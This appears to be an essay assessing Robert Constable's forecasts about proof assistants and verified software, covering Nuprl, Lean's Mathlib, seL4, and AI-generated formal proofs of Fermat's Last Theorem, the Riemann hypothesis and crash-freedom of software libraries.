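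Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. But people sometimes run, so a cautious designer might assume speeds of up to 10 meters per second, close to a sprinter's. The cart would then have to brake whenever anyone is within 5.5 meters, so it would hardly ever move in a busy corridor.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of the world need not be complete, which nobody could achieve anyway, because the detail it requires depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. This is a good answer for the cart, since a model of its corridor can leave out nearly everything about the hospital. It is less convincing for a system that advises a government or does research, because the ways it could cause harm are much harder to list in advance.

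Probabilities don't remove this difficulty. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a collision is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and the designers are 99% sure the model is right. If they know nothing about what happens when the model is wrong, the best overall bound they can give is slightly more than 1%, nearly all of which comes from their doubt about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several world models at once, which could help if the alternatives are specific enough to analyze.

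The cart also suggests where correctness by construction could fit in a mostly learned system. A neural network can choose the route and recognize the room numbers, while a short program with a proof decides when to brake. The proof holds however the network chooses the route, because the braking program can always override it. But it still depends on the sensors that detect people, and if those use a neural network too, the designers have to rely on tests for that part.

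## Proof assistants as partners in reasoning, and how his forecasts fared

A person working with a proof assistant chooses what to prove and how to approach it. The assistant fills in routine steps and rejects any step that doesn't follow, much as the cart's proved braking program can overrule the route its neural network proposes. Constable calls the pairing of person and assistant a "human/machine partnership" and says that watching an expert use a proof assistant is likely to stun a newcomer.

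For example, suppose someone wants to prove that for any number n there is a larger prime. The person supplies the clever part, which is to look at a prime factor p of n! + 1, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. The assistant's library already contains the theorem that every number above 1 has a prime factor, so p exists. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so it would divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is larger than n. Small programs called tactics can find most of these steps. The finished theorem joins the library, and later proofs can use it in a single step. Constable calls proof assistants "an addictive technology", partly because they improve the more people use them.

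### Turning programs back into proofs

The Cornell group also got the idea for a theorem about logic from Nuprl. First-order logic covers "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for every" and "there is". Kurt Gödel had shown that its classical rules are complete, meaning that they can prove every statement that is true by its logical form alone. In 1947, the Dutch logician Evert Beth began investigating whether the same holds for constructive logic, also called intuitionistic logic. Constable and Bickford (2018) give an answer in *Intuitionistic Completeness of First-Order Logic*, using programs as evidence.

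The program λ(x.λ(y.x)) is evidence for A ⇒ (B ⇒ A) whatever A and B stand for. Constable and Bickford call such evidence uniform. They proved that, in a slightly simplified logic, a statement has a proof exactly when it has uniform evidence. Their procedure for turning the evidence into a proof takes the program apart layer by layer. In this example, the outer λ becomes the step "assume A", the inner λ becomes "assume B", and the final x becomes "use the first assumption". Nuprl would extract the same program from the resulting proof.

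Constable and Bickford had to simplify the logic because of how it handles assumptions of False. The statement False ⇒ A is constructively valid, and a function that always returns 17 counts as evidence for it, because there is no evidence for False and so the function can never be called. But a proof can't be recovered from the number 17. They therefore worked in minimal logic, which has no special rule for False, and used a translation by Harvey Friedman to extend the result to the full logic. They say this result differs from what one would expect from Gödel's theorem, because uniform evidence is a stricter requirement than truth in every constructive model.

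Nuprl helped mainly by providing examples. The group extracted programs from proofs every day, and its members could still see the structure of the proof in many of the programs. This led them to conjecture that the process could be reversed. They also wrote the reverse procedure as a Nuprl tactic, so Nuprl can rebuild a proof from a program.

Constable ends the interview by speculating that a force of nature may have given humans mechanisms that spread and preserve information, and that people built proof assistants to serve this side of themselves. He thinks that in the very long term, much more advanced descendants of today's systems might be "seen by nature as part of us". He offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to think of an event that would confirm or refute it.

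### Verified software from 2014 to 2024

Constable told Muehlhauser that, to attract research funding, he had made about eight predictions looking five to seven years ahead, and that he had been right more often than wrong. He was confident predicting that far ahead, had "ideas and hopes" about ten years out, and had only beliefs about the long term.

Constable correctly predicted that the five years to 2019 would bring more striking examples of verified and correct-by-construction software. IronFleet, Verdi's Raft and Chapar were all available by 2017, when Fonseca and colleagues searched them for bugs. Mozilla began shipping verified cryptographic code in Firefox in 2017, and Google did the same in Chrome in 2018. Google's code came from Fiat Cryptography, a tool that generates programs together with Coq proofs, so it was correct by construction in Constable's sense.

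He also predicted that there would be no major industrial effort for at least ten years, until 2024, because the method would remain too expensive for widespread use. One of his examples of verified software was seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

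Halfway through the decade, the programmer Hillel Wayne was still trying to explain why so few people used formal methods. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (2019), he compared the field's researchers to "a few tiny bands foraging in the Steppe". Constable's forecast holds, because he had allowed for "incremental effects on certain key systems". The browsers are the best evidence against it, since they put verified code on an enormous number of computers, but that code was a small part of each browser, in an area where mistakes are especially harmful.

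Companies also found ways to avoid the effort of full verification. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the proof assistant Lean for Cedar, a language in which its customers specify who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS builds an executable model of Cedar, proves security properties of the model, and then runs the model and the production code on the same inputs to look for differences. The proofs therefore cover only the model, and AWS relies on testing to check that the production code matches it.

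Constable expected military and security agencies to be more willing to pay, because cost is rarely decisive in warfare. The later history of the seL4 kernel fits this. In August 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that seL4 prevents programs from learning information without authorization on 64-bit Arm processors. It had proved that the kernel works correctly there in 2024, and that programs can't tamper with each other's data in 2025. Even for a famous verified system, extending the guarantees to another type of processor took years.

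### Lean and the spread of proof assistants

Constable named about ten leading proof assistants in the interview, but not Lean, which Leonardo de Moura had started at Microsoft Research only the year before. He predicted that "new systems will emerge", but did not foresee that one of them, Lean, would overtake most of those he named.

Lean's rise probably owes more to its library than to its type theory, which is close to Coq's. Since 2017, mathematicians have been building Mathlib, a single library in which all the definitions are meant to work together. For example, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, added the theory of the Riemann zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who proves a theorem about the function can now start from their work, which is the same effect that Constable had found addictive.

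Mathlib also uses classical logic freely. Its standard assumptions include the axiom of choice, which implies the law of "P or not-P" that Constable's logic leaves out. A Lean proof therefore need not contain a program, which most mathematicians don't mind. Lean, the most successful proof assistant among mathematicians, owes much of its appeal to nonconstructive proofs, which Constable's method excludes.

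Constable thought Coq had a chance of wide adoption at universities. He also predicted that within five years this kind of programming would appear in online courses and move into select colleges and top high schools. His predictions came closest for universities, where he could already name Cornell, Harvard, MIT and others as "invested". Universities have also taught with Lean, another proof assistant. Kevin Buzzard has used it with undergraduates at Imperial College London since 2017, and in 2019 he and Mohammad Pedramfar released the *Natural Number Game*, in which players prove facts of arithmetic in a web browser. Proof assistants still appear to be rare in high schools, though Constable also said, more cautiously, that they would get there "sooner or later".

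Constable predicted, without giving a date, that research teams would work through a shared proof assistant, and they now do. In 2024, Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, imply which others. That makes about 22 million questions. Volunteers could divide them up without having to trust one another, because Lean checked every contribution. The project was completed in December 2025, according to Lean's list of milestones.

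### Machine learning that finds proofs

Constable's most successful forecast, also undated, was that machine learning would "eventually" have a major impact on proof assistants, as people taught the programs how experts handle subtasks. The learned system would guide the search for a proof, and the proof assistant would check the result. This is the same idea as checking a learned program's answers without proving anything about how it learned.

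A language model proposes a step or a whole proof. Lean either accepts it or returns an error, and the model tries again. Even a thousand wrong guesses waste only computing time, because Lean keeps them out of the finished proof. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

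By 2026, it often needed much less help. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995, and Buzzard had been leading a community effort to formalize it since 2024. Claude wrote the formal version in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had formulated the results fully in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

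Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero and has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he says that Claude went far beyond him toward the end. Constable had imagined machines learning to handle subtasks for an expert, but Claude did much of the difficult mathematics in this proof, including parts that Alpöge did not know well.

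The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and people established that it was correct in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this check, a file could define its terms so that a theorem with a famous name was trivial.
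4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

The last check addresses the problem that led Anand and Rahli to verify Nuprl's rules in Coq. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the raw proof, so that any malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

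### Whether people can read the proofs

Constable hoped for proofs that people could read as well as trust. He said that an expert using a proof assistant could produce a readable formal proof as the record of an hour's work, and he predicted more books of readable formal mathematics. His model was *Software Foundations*, an online textbook by Benjamin Pierce and colleagues that students can run in Coq. *Software Foundations* has since grown into a series, and in 2025 Tao published another book of this kind, a Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*.

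The recent proofs of famous theorems are very different. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a useful comparison, the length of Georges Gonthier's older landmark proof of the four-color theorem.

| Formal proof | Proof assistant | Approximate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem (2005) | Coq | 60,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | Lean | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, original (November 20, 2026) | Lean | 17 million |
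| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition (November 25, 2026) | Lean | 300,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition (November 25, 2026) | Lean | 76,000 |

The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was so long partly because Mathlib lacked much of the mathematics it needed. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code and the rest builds tools for it. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting unused code, but this removed at most 8%. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite it, making it more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed all his checks and proves exactly the same statements.

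The length of a formal proof is therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty. It is also a poor measure of readability, since the readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. Readers need explanations of why each part is there, which the checker ignores. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with AI's help. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further claims but proved none of them outright.

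In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) points out that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it. He also notes that on the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo also tried to prove the hypothesis. People could read Masullo's draft, and within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

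In the partnership Constable describes, making a proof readable takes little extra work, because the person has guided the proof and knows why it works. When the machine finds most of the proof, somebody has to work out the explanation afterwards. AI can help with that too, so his hope may still come true, but the readable proof is no longer simply a record of how someone found it.

### The falling cost of verified software

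AI has also weakened the reason Constable gave for his industrial forecast. In October 2026, about two and a half years after the ten-year forecast period ended, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic argues that verification is no longer impractical for most real projects.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the test program would not crash on any input up to the size limit. While looking for proofs, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library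 libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Unlike the proofs for ShadowDB, these proofs don't depend on the compiler, because they concern the compiled code. But most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm processors, where the compiled code is different. The specification also covers very little of what a library should do. An image library that turned every picture into a black rectangle would meet it if the library never crashed. The proof of seL4 covers much more of the program's behavior, so the 20 person-years it took can't be compared directly with Claude's work.

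According to OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 per instruction. Nobody will read these proofs, but that matters less than it would for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because few people want to know why a software library doesn't crash.

Programmers have quickly changed their minds about formal verification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recalls writing in December 2025 that AI was making formal verification mainstream, and says that it had become mainstream eleven months later. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks AI has made proofs easier to produce and has also increased the need for them, because programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write for them.

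As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the work is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a Claude model to describe part of Anthropic's software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But they warn that such proofs apply to the model's description of the software, and someone still has to check that the description matches the code and that the proved properties are the ones users need.

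Most of this work verifies finished code, whereas Constable preferred to develop a program and its proof together. AI agents can now do that too. In a recent experiment, an agent received the requirements for a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor. It wrote formal specifications for the parts that only compute, then wrote programs and proofs in Rocq and extracted ordinary code from them. The program handled all 47 instructions of the basic RISC-V set, and nobody intervened after supplying the requirements. The proofs did not cover input and output, as in ShadowDB, where the code that sends and receives messages was also unproved.
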